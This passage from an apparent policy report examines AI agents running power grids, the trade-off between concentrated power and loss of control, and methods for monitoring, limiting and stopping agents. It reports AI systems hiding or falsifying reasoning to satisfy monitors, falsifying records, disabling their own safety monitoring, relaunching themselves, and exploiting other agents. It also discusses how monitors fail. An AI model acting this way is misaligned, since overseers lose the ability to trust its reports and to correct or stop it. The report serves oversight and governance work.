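Those sources told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests the models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The companies' staff and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models.

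OpenAI's spokesperson replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. Anthropic also said it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

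The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how large the gap between private and public models is. The existence of a gap is much better established. Neither company denies it in its reply, and both have published mathematics that came from unreleased models. Anthropic used one for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

A company that keeps its best models to itself could still sell some of what they produce, for example through products for business or science, but it would decide who benefits and when. If its research agents discovered a flaw in equipment that every grid company uses, it could warn all of them at once, or protect its own customers first and use this to win new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already have this kind of knowledge about cryptographic weaknesses, which they are keeping secret.

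Early access to AI models can also concentrate power. Mayer Brown reports that in June 2026 another AI developer besides Anthropic gave its new models first to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. A utility in such a group can start fixing its software weeks before one outside it. The OECD warns that selective access could favour large companies already established in cloud services, cybersecurity and finance.

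Private models could also help a company extend its lead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's stock market filing, describes the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. Suppose a private model makes one company's research 50% faster than it would be without AI, while a rival's weaker models make its research only 20% faster. If they start level, after two years the first company will have made as much progress as it would have made in 3 years without AI, and the second as much as in 2.4 years, a gap of about seven months. If better models speed up research further, the gap will grow faster.

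However, private knowledge may not give anyone lasting power, mainly because other companies can often make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found weaknesses in cryptography separately. A company that wants to dominate an industry has to stay ahead for years, but a few months are enough for an attacker who knows about a flaw that nobody else has found.

### Seven founders and one share

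If a supplier can decide who gets agents, it matters who decides within the supplier. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 gives an unusually clear answer for one company. It divides the common stock into five classes, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains them. The four most relevant here are:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
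|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote on most questions, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. So agreement among four people is apparently enough to decide these questions. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company, but this won't reduce the share's voting power. The share disappears only after the holding company has had fewer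 than three founders for 90 days.

The trust is the main check on the founders. It elects most of the company's directors, and its power doesn't expire. Four of its five seats are filled, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would restrain the founders much, because they can overrule it with the employees' support. He expects it to run the company only after enough founders have left.

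The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' new extra votes were meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. This could make the company safer, because the founders could refuse if investors demanded the release of a dangerous model. But the founders could also release such a model over investors' objections. The utilities and governments that depend on Anthropic's agents get no vote on these decisions.

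Such arrangements are common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's product sets it apart, because few companies sell something that could end up running a country's power grid.

Companies can also influence Anthropic without controlling its votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares when Anthropic went public in November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and may have to provide another $10 billion in financing. Neither purchase gives the buyer a majority, but Anthropic would find it hard to ignore the companies that provide its computing power. Amazon also has no vote on most matters, but its reported warning to the government led to the shutdown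 in June.

### Could anyone keep this power?

Open-weight models could take away much of a supplier's power, because a utility can run a copy on its own computers and nobody can withdraw it. The best open models are some months behind the strongest public ones, but that hardly matters for many infrastructure tasks. In the smart-home test, for example, one of the best agents ran on a model small enough for a household computer. The delay matters more in cyber defence, where a utility may face an attacker with a newer model. The usual comparison also understates the delay, because it leaves out models that companies haven't released. If open models are six months behind public ones, and private models are another six months ahead, then open models are a year behind private ones.

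Governments are another check on companies. In June the Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's founders, its trust and its shareholders with a single letter. But this moved the decision from a few founders to a few officials. Mayer Brown calls the legal basis novel because the department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in law.

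Courts can restrain officials, though they may be too slow. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, and Anthropic restored the models before the month ended. The two rulings in the Pentagon dispute took months. People in other countries have even less protection, because they can't vote out the officials who control their supply of AI.

Someone who gains power through AI agents could lose it if a rival state stole the models or the agents stopped obeying. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. A leader who relied on such a model to run a government might not know whether it was following the leader's plan or a different one.

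A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* writes that if an AI system could take over a country and then handed power to the person who had asked for it, that would be some evidence that the system does what people want. But a person who attempts such a coup would probably also make it easy for a disloyal system to take power for itself, because they would already have replaced the staff who might have refused to help and who could also have checked the agents.

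## Do safeguards against one risk make the other worse?

Keeping human staff guards against both a coup and a loss of control, but other safeguards seem to reduce one risk at the expense of the other. The argument that this is unavoidable goes as follows:

1. Few developers and central supervision make dangerous agents easier to find and stop.
2. They also give those developers and supervisors more power over everyone else.
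3. Many developers and open access spread power more widely.
4. They also multiply interactions that nobody oversees.
5. So whatever reduces one risk increases the other.

The argument that safeguards against one risk make the other worse is weaker than it looks. Central control can fail everywhere at once, and wide access to agents can still leave a few companies in control of the computers, data and networks the agents need.

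### When a safety rule causes the failure

Germany's power grid once had a safety rule that could have caused a blackout. European grids run at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz), and the frequency rises when plants produce more power than people use. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explains that a German requirement from 2005/2006 made plants on the low-voltage network, including solar panels, switch off immediately at 50.2 Hz. There was very little solar power at the time.

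By 2012 Germany had so much solar power that switching it all off at once could have left the grid badly short of electricity. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), compares the possible loss to losing 9 to 13 large power plants, while Europe's reserves could replace only 3 gigawatts. If a large plant produces about 1 gigawatt, the loss would have been three to four times what the reserves could cover.

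The government ordered retrofits. According to pv Europe's *Fact check*, older systems above 10 kilowatts now switch off at different frequencies, and newer ones gradually reduce their output as the frequency rises. The systems still follow common rules, but they no longer all switch off together. A shutdown standard for AI agents could have the same flaw as the original rule if a single alarm stopped every agent on the grid at once.

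### What wide access leaves concentrated

A thousand companies could sell AI agents for power grids and still depend on a few model developers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

Open competition between agents could also concentrate resources. Reid and colleagues describe a possible loop in which more capable agents negotiate better deals, earn more money and buy more computing power, which makes them more capable still. Experiments support the claim about better deals, but the full loop is an extrapolation.

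Customers can leave a supplier that treats them badly, but this threat may not restrain a large one. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model a group whose members let a leader decide for them and split a fixed cost $\kappa$ equally. In a group of $m$, each pays $\kappa/m$. If one member leaves, the leader's own share rises by

$$\frac{\kappa}{m-1}-\frac{\kappa}{m}=\frac{\kappa}{m(m-1)}$$

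When a member leaves, the leader loses the equivalent of one-sixth of the total cost in a group of three but only 1/870 in a group of 30, so the leader of a large group can exploit a member with little to lose if that member leaves. Very small groups don't save their members enough to be worth joining. With the values the researchers chose, groups of three to seven are large enough to attract members and small enough for the threat of leaving to restrain the leader, so 30 agents would need at least five groups.

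The researchers then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna. Five began with a single leader of all the agents and five with no leader. At least two groups of suitable size existed in 117 of the 200 periods, but groups kept growing, exploiting their members, and breaking up.

Leaders took most of the gains from cooperation even when the agents began with no leader:

| | Began with one leader | Began with no leader |
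|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two suitable groups | 55% | 62% |
| Members' rounds with exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means members, as a group, did worse than if they had stayed alone. Exploited members always left, but leaders could often replace them. A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, chose to exploit more members in 42% of the leadership decisions the researchers showed it, compared with 32% for Luna.

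In this simple game, leaders could always exploit members, who had no court or regulator and couldn't see how a leader treated anyone else. The game shows that leaving may give members little protection by itself, but it can't be used to estimate how much a public record or a regulator would add.

### Three ways to run the same grid

A country that puts agents in its homes, aggregators and control rooms could buy them all from one supplier and appoint a state inspector. It could instead let many suppliers compete without common rules, or require them to follow common standards for identifying, logging and shutting down agents, with several independent overseers. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tested these three options side by side.

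| | One supplier, state inspector | Many suppliers, no common rules | Many suppliers, common standards, several overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinciding failures | High | Medium | Medium |
| Unplanned interaction | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| A supplier's leverage | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Public's ability to see and contest decisions | Low | Low | Medium to high |

The single supplier handles unplanned interactions between agents best because it can test its agents together and stagger their updates. But one bad update could reach every home and control room. If the inspector found a serious fault, the only choices might be to tolerate it or to switch off all the agents. The public would also have to trust the inspector, whose employer might want to use the supplier's power for itself.

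With many suppliers and no common rules, a fault in one product would usually affect fewer homes, though a fault in a shared model or cloud provider could still affect many. But nobody could test all the agents together or obtain a full record after a failure. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows the danger of interactions among many systems, although investigators didn't attribute it to AI. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that many factors combined to cause it, including generators disconnecting and differences in how voltage was regulated. These grids had common rules, so common rules alone are not enough to prevent such failures.

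Common standards would make it easier to replace a supplier and to trace a failure across several companies. They could also contain a flaw that affects everyone, as the 50.2 Hz rule did, or cost so much to meet that small suppliers give up. The blackout investigation is a useful precedent for independent oversight. Experts from two unaffected operators chaired its 49-member panel, which included grid operators and regulators.

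Much of what this arrangement needs does not yet exist for agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues identities to agents and no way to halt them across platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that ordered such a halt. A national grid has an advantage because a regulator could make the standards a condition of connecting to it.

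### The case for central control

Central control is most attractive when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing a research agent that helps someone make a deadly virus. The chance that at least one developer does so in a given year is about 3% with three developers and about 38% with 47, the number of language model developers the OECD counted in April 2026.

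In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a catastrophe highly likely on the current course. They argue for an international "off switch" that would let governments restrict dangerous AI development and then halt it together. They also list permanent authoritarian rule among the main risks. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

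Davidson and Hadshar, who also worked on *AI-enabled coups*, consider the more limited step of merging the Western projects that aim to build human-level AI. A single project would have no Western rival to race against, and thieves would have fewer security systems to attack. But China might speed up in response and try harder to steal the models.

The merged project could promise to sell access widely and accept outside checks, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that it could break these promises more easily than a company that would lose customers to a competitor. They tentatively conclude that merging would do more harm than good, partly because they put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, but they stress that the answer is very unclear. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher, and that a single project would handle it better, could reasonably conclude the opposite.

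### The case for wide distribution

Supporters of wide distribution doubt that people who gain great power for the sake of safety would use it well. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that people with similar amounts of power depend on one another, which encourages them to act for the common good. An organisation with far more power than everyone else has less of this incentive, and may attract people who want to control it.

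Central control could also slow useful research. The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) contrasts the Soviet Union's centrally run electronics centre at Zelenograd with Silicon Valley, where many firms could try different ideas. The comparison is some evidence for this, but the two countries differed in many other ways.

Access to advanced AI can be widened without releasing everything. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people develop biological weapons, but objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a shared research programme with enough resources to compete with them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* presents open-weight models as a way to prevent concentration, provided that society builds strong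 defences against misuse. Those defences would have to be ready before a dangerous model is released, because nobody can recall the copies.

### A nightwatchman for other stars

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a supervisor for space colonies with overwhelming power but a narrow job. Every spacecraft sent to found a colony would carry a superintelligent AI system, the nightwatchman, which would remain more powerful than anyone there. It would enforce a short code against seizing others' property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The colony would govern itself in other matters.

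Centrally set rules would be enforced locally, because news of a violation could take millions of years to reach another galaxy, too late for a distant government to respond. Legitimate authorities could still change the rules, for example after a vote.

Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. A bad code might become permanent, and the nightwatchman would need extensive surveillance. If every colony had the same design, one bug could endanger them all. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one had a flaw. A single colony that escaped control might then be able to destroy the rest. Forethought calls this an "inherent tradeoff between diversity and security".

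Whether spreading control among many parties makes a system safer depends on how much harm one failure can do. A grid with enough reserves can survive the loss of one supplier in ten, so having many suppliers makes it safer. In research on deadly viruses, one careless laboratory could be enough to cause a disaster, so each additional laboratory adds risk. It would therefore make sense to use grid agents from many suppliers while tightly restricting a few kinds of research.

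Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It also says nobody should trust any current government with such power. Developers can't currently provide those guarantees, so the proposal gives little support to a central AI supervisor today.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay that Forethought does not endorse, describes a similar hypothetical system on Earth. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences that might threaten it. It would also block attempts to shut it down, except through a procedure agreed in advance. This would stop someone planning a coup from disabling the system, but it would also stop people from correcting the system if it were faulty. The essay avoids much of this problem by assuming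 that developers have already learned to build AI they can trust.

### Dividing the authority

The same essay suggests splitting the supervisor into parts. One system would choose an action, another would check whether it was allowed, and a third would carry it out. Alternatively, American and Chinese systems could monitor each other, though the essay leaves open who would settle a dispute between them.

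*AgentCity* (2026) gives people a larger role. Agents write the operating rules, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) combines central and distributed controls. Its suggestions include independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, publicly owned AI infrastructure, and expiry dates on AI systems' authority to make decisions.

Whether dividing authority reduces both risks depends partly on how many overseers must agree. Suppose an overseer fails to stop dangerous agents in 20% of cases and wrongly stops safe ones in 5%, either by mistake or to put pressure on someone. If three such overseers make their errors independently, the results are:

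| Who can order a shutdown | Dangerous agents keep running | Safe agents are stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three together | 48.8% | 0.01% |

If any one of the three overseers can cut off the grid's agents, nearly all the dangerous agents are caught, but each overseer could abuse that power alone. Requiring all three to agree makes abuse very hard but leaves almost half of the dangerous agents running. Requiring two of the three to agree catches more dangerous agents than having only one overseer, and is harder to abuse. Waiting for a second overseer could be slow in an emergency, so the grid's operator might let any one overseer order a short pause and require a second to extend it.

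These figures are invented, and the benefit shrinks if the overseers make the same mistakes. That could easily happen if one minister appoints all three or if they all use the same AI model to review the evidence. Overseers also need the power to act. The agents that objected to cheating in the DeepMind experiment didn't have that power. Clark reports that the researchers recommend graduated penalties and a procedure for resolving disputes.

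### Which safeguards reduce both risks?

A safeguard can reduce both risks because one party can gain control without another losing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that several parties can lose control at the same time. By the same reasoning, some measures should help several parties keep it.

| Safeguard | Effect on the two risks | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Crews who regularly practise without agents | Reduces both | Studies of automation and lost skills, none of them on grid agents |
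| A tested replacement from an unrelated supplier | Reduces both | The June 2026 shutdown for leverage; model tests suggest a smaller gain for shared errors |
| Common rules with staggered responses | Reduces coinciding failures without giving one supplier control | Germany's solar retrofit |
| Several independent overseers with power to act | Reduces both | Mostly argument |
| One switch for every agent | Trades concentration of power for easier shutdown | The June 2026 shutdown for the power it gives |
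| Strong models for approved users only | Trades concentration of power for less misuse | The same shutdown for the power; argument for the safety benefit |
| Open-weight models | Trades control over misuse for less supplier leverage | Mostly argument |

The evidence is better for the dangers of central control than for its benefits. The June 2026 shutdown showed how powerful a single government order can be, but we can't tell from it how many attacks the order prevented, if any. There is also little evidence that wide distribution protects people, and the simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give a reason to doubt that distribution is enough. Sienicki and Sienicki consider neither concentrated nor widespread access automatically safe, because the outcome depends on whether people can hold decision-makers to account and contest their decisions.

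An expiry date could limit the harm from a safeguard that concentrates power. For example, a government might restrict a model for 90 days and need an independent body's approval to extend the restriction. The body would have to see the evidence of danger, including any secret evidence, to judge whether the restriction was still necessary.

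## How can large numbers of agents be monitored and stopped?

An overseer with the authority to stop dangerous agents still has to notice the danger and stop the agents without blacking out the grid. Both are easier with bounded deployment, which means deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do.

Suppose an aggregator wants an agent to run 20,000 home batteries. Each battery can supply 5 kW, so together they can supply 100 MW. Nine other aggregators plan to use similar agents, which brings the total to 1,000 MW.

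### Deciding what the agent may do

The aggregator could start with a hazard analysis such as STPA to find commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked correctly. Al-Refai and colleagues also want engineers to define the conditions an agent is designed for, detect when it is operating outside them, and switch to a safe fallback. For the battery agent, those conditions might include a normal grid frequency and meter readings less than a minute old. This work takes specialists' time, and they have to repeat it when the grid changes. There is little evidence yet on how many accidents it prevents in systems with AI agents.

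Next, the aggregator has to set limits. Stix and colleagues offer a framework for this that avoids an unsettled question. Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, but an operator can already decide where to use a system and what to connect it to. The framework has three parts:

- The deployment context is the agent's task together with its setting. In the military, an agent that transcribes old documents is much less dangerous than one that helps to choose targets. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before people can react, as in critical infrastructure.
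- Affordances are what the agent's surroundings make it able to do. The battery agent needs a connection to the battery controllers and a source of prices, but it doesn't need an email account.
- Permissions are what the agent is authorised to do with its affordances. It may set charging schedules, for example, but not change the controllers' software.

For each affordance, the aggregator would ask whether the task requires it, list everything it makes possible, and set permissions that block the harmful possibilities. For example, the connection to the controllers would let the agent empty all 20,000 batteries at once, so the aggregator could forbid the agent to change their total output by more than 10 MW a minute or to run any battery below 20% charge. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They would prohibit a few uses, such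 as direct control of nuclear weapons.

The main drawback of restricting an agent is that it becomes less useful. Stix and colleagues expect that commercial pressure will loosen the limits over time, and warn that future systems might persuade people to grant them more access.

The case for the framework is based on reasoning, but the tests on the Greek grid's digital twin are good experimental evidence for one part of the framework, enforcing permissions with software outside the model.

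An early version of the AI Scientist ran with few restrictions on its code. In one run it kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in, and in another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Fixed caps on storage and the number of running programs would have contained both problems.

### Testing the agents together

The aggregator also has to find out how its agent behaves alongside the other nine. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, the first of two reports from Australia's Gradient Institute, recommend testing in four stages:

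1. Simulation: the agents run on a simplified model of the grid.
2. Sandbox: they run on a realistic copy of the system, with no connection to real equipment.
3. Pilot: the agent controls perhaps 500 real batteries, with extra staff watching.
4. Full use: the agent controls all 20,000 batteries, and monitoring continues.

If two stages give conflicting results, the aggregator should find out why before continuing. The tests check for misunderstandings, shared blind spots, conflicting goals, errors that spread between agents, agents that give in to the majority, and wrong assumptions about what other agents know.

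A pilot can be misleading because the extra staff may fix coordination problems before anyone records them. A pilot with 500 homes also can't reveal swings that begin only with hundreds of thousands of homes, as in the earlier feedback example. A simulation can include that many homes, but it may leave out something important about the real grid.

Rare failures are hard to find at any stage. If the ten agents interact dangerously on one evening in 1,000, the chance that 300 simulated evenings all go well is

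$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$$

It would take about 3,000 evenings to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The 2025 report therefore recommends deliberately creating difficult conditions, for example by cutting communications, delaying data or adding a faulty agent.

It also suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the real rate. With a factor of five, a simulated rate of 0.1% gives an estimate of 0.5%. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and the method doesn't help if the simulation shows no failures, because the estimate is then zero whatever the factor.

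Testing many agents takes a lot of computing power, and a small change in an agent's instructions can make earlier results unreliable. In their follow-up framework of August 2026, Reid and colleagues still see a wide gap between what these tests measure and what happens in real use. Staged tests can find faults, but passing them is weak evidence that a group of agents is safe.

### Knowing which agent did what

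Suppose the battery agent starts 20 helper agents and one of them sends a wrong command. If all 21 use the same login, the aggregator can't tell which one to stop. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy its own identity, tied to a named person responsible for it. Helpers should get only the permissions their part of the task needs.

The system should also check those permissions before every important action. If the grid operator lowers the battery agent's limit from 100 MW to 50 MW at noon, a check made at 8 a.m. is then out of date. The technology for managing identities within one company is mature, so the main drawbacks are administrative work and slightly slower actions.

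Records are just as important, and they have to be kept where agents can't tamper with them, because agents falsified records in both the smart-home test and the transcripts METR studied. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible, and each company can sign its own entries.

A signature shows who vouches for an entry, but doesn't guarantee that the entry is true. If the battery agent records 80 MW of output and a separate meter shows 50 MW, the aggregator should trust the meter until it knows more. Detailed records also reduce privacy, because a household's battery use can reveal when people are at home.

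Records should also show where each piece of information came from. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of which agent created the file, and from what source, could have exposed the mistake early.

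### Watching the group

People monitoring agents can keep good records of each one and still miss what the group is doing. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Where only two or three stations competed, profit margins rose by about 36%, even though the programs could not message each other. An inspector reading one station's records might have seen nothing wrong, because the pattern appeared only across stations.

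On the grid, a monitor can detect agents moving together without seeing inside any of them. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of one agent's changes in output, $n$ the number of agents, and $\rho$ the correlation between their changes. The typical change in the group's total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]}$$

If each of the ten battery agents typically changes its output by 10 MW, their total output typically changes by about 32 MW when they act independently, 53 MW when their changes have a correlation of 0.2, and 100 MW when they all move in step. Monitoring each agent separately can't distinguish these cases, because each agent's output typically changes by 10 MW in all three.

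A high total doesn't prove that something is wrong, because a cold evening can give every agent the same good reason to act. The monitor has to compare the total with what would be expected for the weather and prices at the time. It also needs data that competing companies may not want to share, although a grid operator already measures much of the power flow.

Monitoring groups of agents is useful only if somebody acts on the results. OpenAI let its test continue after the June alert about its agents' message board. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

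### AI that monitors AI

People can't read everything that large numbers of agents do, but an AI monitor could read every action and send people only the suspicious ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the 20,000 hourly actions in the earlier review example, people would have 100 false alarms to check each hour. That would take two reviewers, compared with the 333 needed to check every action.

An AI monitor may make the same mistakes as the agents it watches. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful actions and a harmful plan has ten steps. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten steps would be one in ten billion. But if the agent and the monitor both rely on the same wrong limit for a power line, the monitor may approve every step. A monitor that uses a different company's model might do the same.

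A monitor can also accept an agent's account too readily, as METR's investigators found with the model that read their transcripts. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't always match what the agent does next.

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues recommends comparing an AI monitor's judgements with those of people on a sample from the system the monitor will watch. The operator should repeat the comparison whenever the agents or the monitor change. The operator can also add known errors to the agents' actions and count how many the monitor and the human reviewers catch. This takes staff time, but it lets the operator measure the detection rate for the kinds of error it thought to include.

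Monitoring is safer when the monitor has information that the agents didn't supply, such as separate meter readings, and when fixed rules enforce the most important limits. Developers should also keep the monitor's scores out of the agents' training, because training on them could teach agents to satisfy the monitor without behaving better. Agents must not be able to change the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

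### Slowing agents down automatically

Some failures happen too fast for any reviewer to stop. Giving each agent a different delay would stagger their actions, but it would also slow their response when the grid needs help quickly. Germany's solar retrofit is encouraging evidence for staggering, though solar systems don't adapt to one another as agents can.

Circuit breakers, in the financial-market sense, are limits that trip automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest several levels, from limiting how often agents may act to pausing the whole system. For instance, if the ten aggregators' total output changed by more than 200 MW in five minutes, each agent might have to wait longer between actions. A larger change would stop them from issuing new commands.

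The trip levels are hard to choose, because a breaker set too low trips on ordinary cold evenings and one set too high trips after the damage is done. Reid and colleagues would keep some levels secret so that agents can't adapt to them, but companies on a power grid need to know the rules to plan around them. The best evidence for breakers, such as the trading halt in the 2010 flash crash, comes from financial markets.

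### Stopping the agents without stopping the power

If the battery agent develops a fault, the aggregator should be able to isolate it by cutting its connections and cancelling its login. The shutdown also has to reach any helpers the agent has started. Reid and colleagues recommend a stop signal that passes from each agent to its helpers, plus a time limit on every helper in case the signal fails. Other agents must be notified that the stop was deliberate, or one of them may restart the faulty agent.

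Stopping all ten aggregators' agents is more dangerous. Suppose it is early evening, the batteries are supplying their full 1,000 MW, and the grid has 600 MW of reserves. If the batteries switch off along with the agents, the grid is 400 MW short even after using all its reserves. If they instead start recharging at 5 kW each, the shortfall grows to 1,400 MW. Parts of the grid would probably lose power, even if the fault that prompted the shutdown was minor.

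One solution is to stop the agents one at a time, ten minutes apart, so that power stations can replace each 100 MW. But the last agent would keep running for 90 minutes after the first one stopped, which is too long if the agents are doing serious harm.

A better design separates the agent from the equipment. The operator can stop all ten agents immediately while a simple controller in each home keeps the battery on its current schedule for a few minutes, then slowly reduces its output. The controller needs its own fixed limits, because the current schedule may be the problem. It also has to work without the agent, the AI model or the cloud. The drawback is that this requires extra equipment that may go unused for years.

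After that, people have to run the system, which they can do only if they have practised. A written plan may depend on a password that has expired or an engineer who has left. The crew's phones may use the same network as the agents. Their skills may also have faded, as the study of Polish doctors suggests.

A drill could start with one district on a mild day. The aggregator stops the agent without telling the crew the exact time, measures how long the crew needs to take control, and fixes whatever delayed them. Later drills can cover more homes and harder conditions. If ten people each spend a day a month on this, the drills take 120 working days a year, or roughly half of one full-time job. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some everyday decisions to people, which keeps up their skills between drills.

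### Repair and investigation

Engineers can restore an agent's settings and files from a copy saved before the fault. This addresses errors that would otherwise stay in the system and mislead other agents. But restoring the copy doesn't recharge an empty battery, and the aggregator can't cancel the agent's power sales to another company on its own. A waiting period before large trades become final would give people time to object, but would slow trading.

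Finding the cause of a failure may require an independent investigation, like the one after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. If AI agents were involved, investigators would also have to explain how each one reached its decisions. Companies may resist because an investigation can expose trade secrets or lead to claims for damages. Agreeing on who will hand over which records is easier before a failure than after one.

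Investigators may find that no single agent was at fault, as in the 600-megawatt example. Retraining either agent would not help unless someone made their rules match.

Sharing the results also matters. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases mostly contain failures that are already publicly known, while companies don't disclose those they catch internally. An aggregator may therefore repeat a mistake that a competitor discovered months earlier.

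### When no one controls the whole group

The Gradient Institute's 2026 framework sorts these controls by who is able to use them. The table applies it to the main controls in this example:

| Control | One organisation runs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The organisation issues it | Members use a shared system | Voluntary, and many agents have none |
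| Records | One complete log | Each member signs its own part | Each organisation has only its own |
| Testing | All agents together | Joint tests, if the rules require them | Imitations of unknown agents |
| Group monitoring | The organisation sees everything | Members combine their data | Nobody sees the whole group |
| Stopping | The organisation can stop every agent | Members stop their own, and the shared system can pause all of them | Each organisation can only withdraw its own |
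| Reversal | Restore an earlier state | Waiting periods and dispute procedures | Little or no recourse |

The ten aggregators belong in the middle column if the grid operator sets common rules. Without such rules, each could test and stop its own agent but would have to guess what the other nine were doing. Reid and colleagues say most of the controls could help in principle but give little data on how well they work, so a company can't assume that adopting more of them makes it safe.

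An organisation can also lose control of the whole group without noticing. Suppose the aggregator built its customer service agent to talk to people, but a customer sends a personal AI agent to change a battery's settings. The system now includes an agent that the aggregator has never tested. For agents that deal with strangers, Reid and colleagues recommend treating every message as untrusted. The safest option is to give such agents a narrow task and very few permissions, so that a successful deception can do little damage.

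Shared identity systems for agents are beginning to appear, especially in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the buyer's bank see that an agent made a purchase. Agents can also identify themselves to websites through Web Bot Auth, but this is voluntary. Technical standards exist for digital credentials that anyone can check, and the main thing missing is an issuer that everyone trusts. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically.

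Agent identities are much less useful if one person can create any number of them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. A system that judged an agent by how many others vouched for it could mistake one person's agents for independent ones. Tying each agent to a verified person or company would prevent this, but would require identity checks, and people would lose some privacy.

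Cancelling an identity is harder than issuing one, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Current systems avoid this problem by using credentials that expire quickly, which suits an agent that runs for an hour better than one that manages batteries for years. Short expiry times also mean that an outage at the issuer could stop all the agents at once. If credentials lasted an hour and the outage lasted as long as Amazon's in 2025, every agent on the grid would lose its authority to act, and the batteries would need the same local controllers as in a deliberate shutdown.

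## Which laws and institutions cover these systems, and what has been proposed?

Operators can adopt most of these technical controls voluntarily, but few laws require them to, and those laws usually each cover a single AI system, company or sector. Governments have also published advice, and AI companies have made promises, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring either.

### What the EU requires

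The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. It treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. A safety component directly protects equipment or people. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

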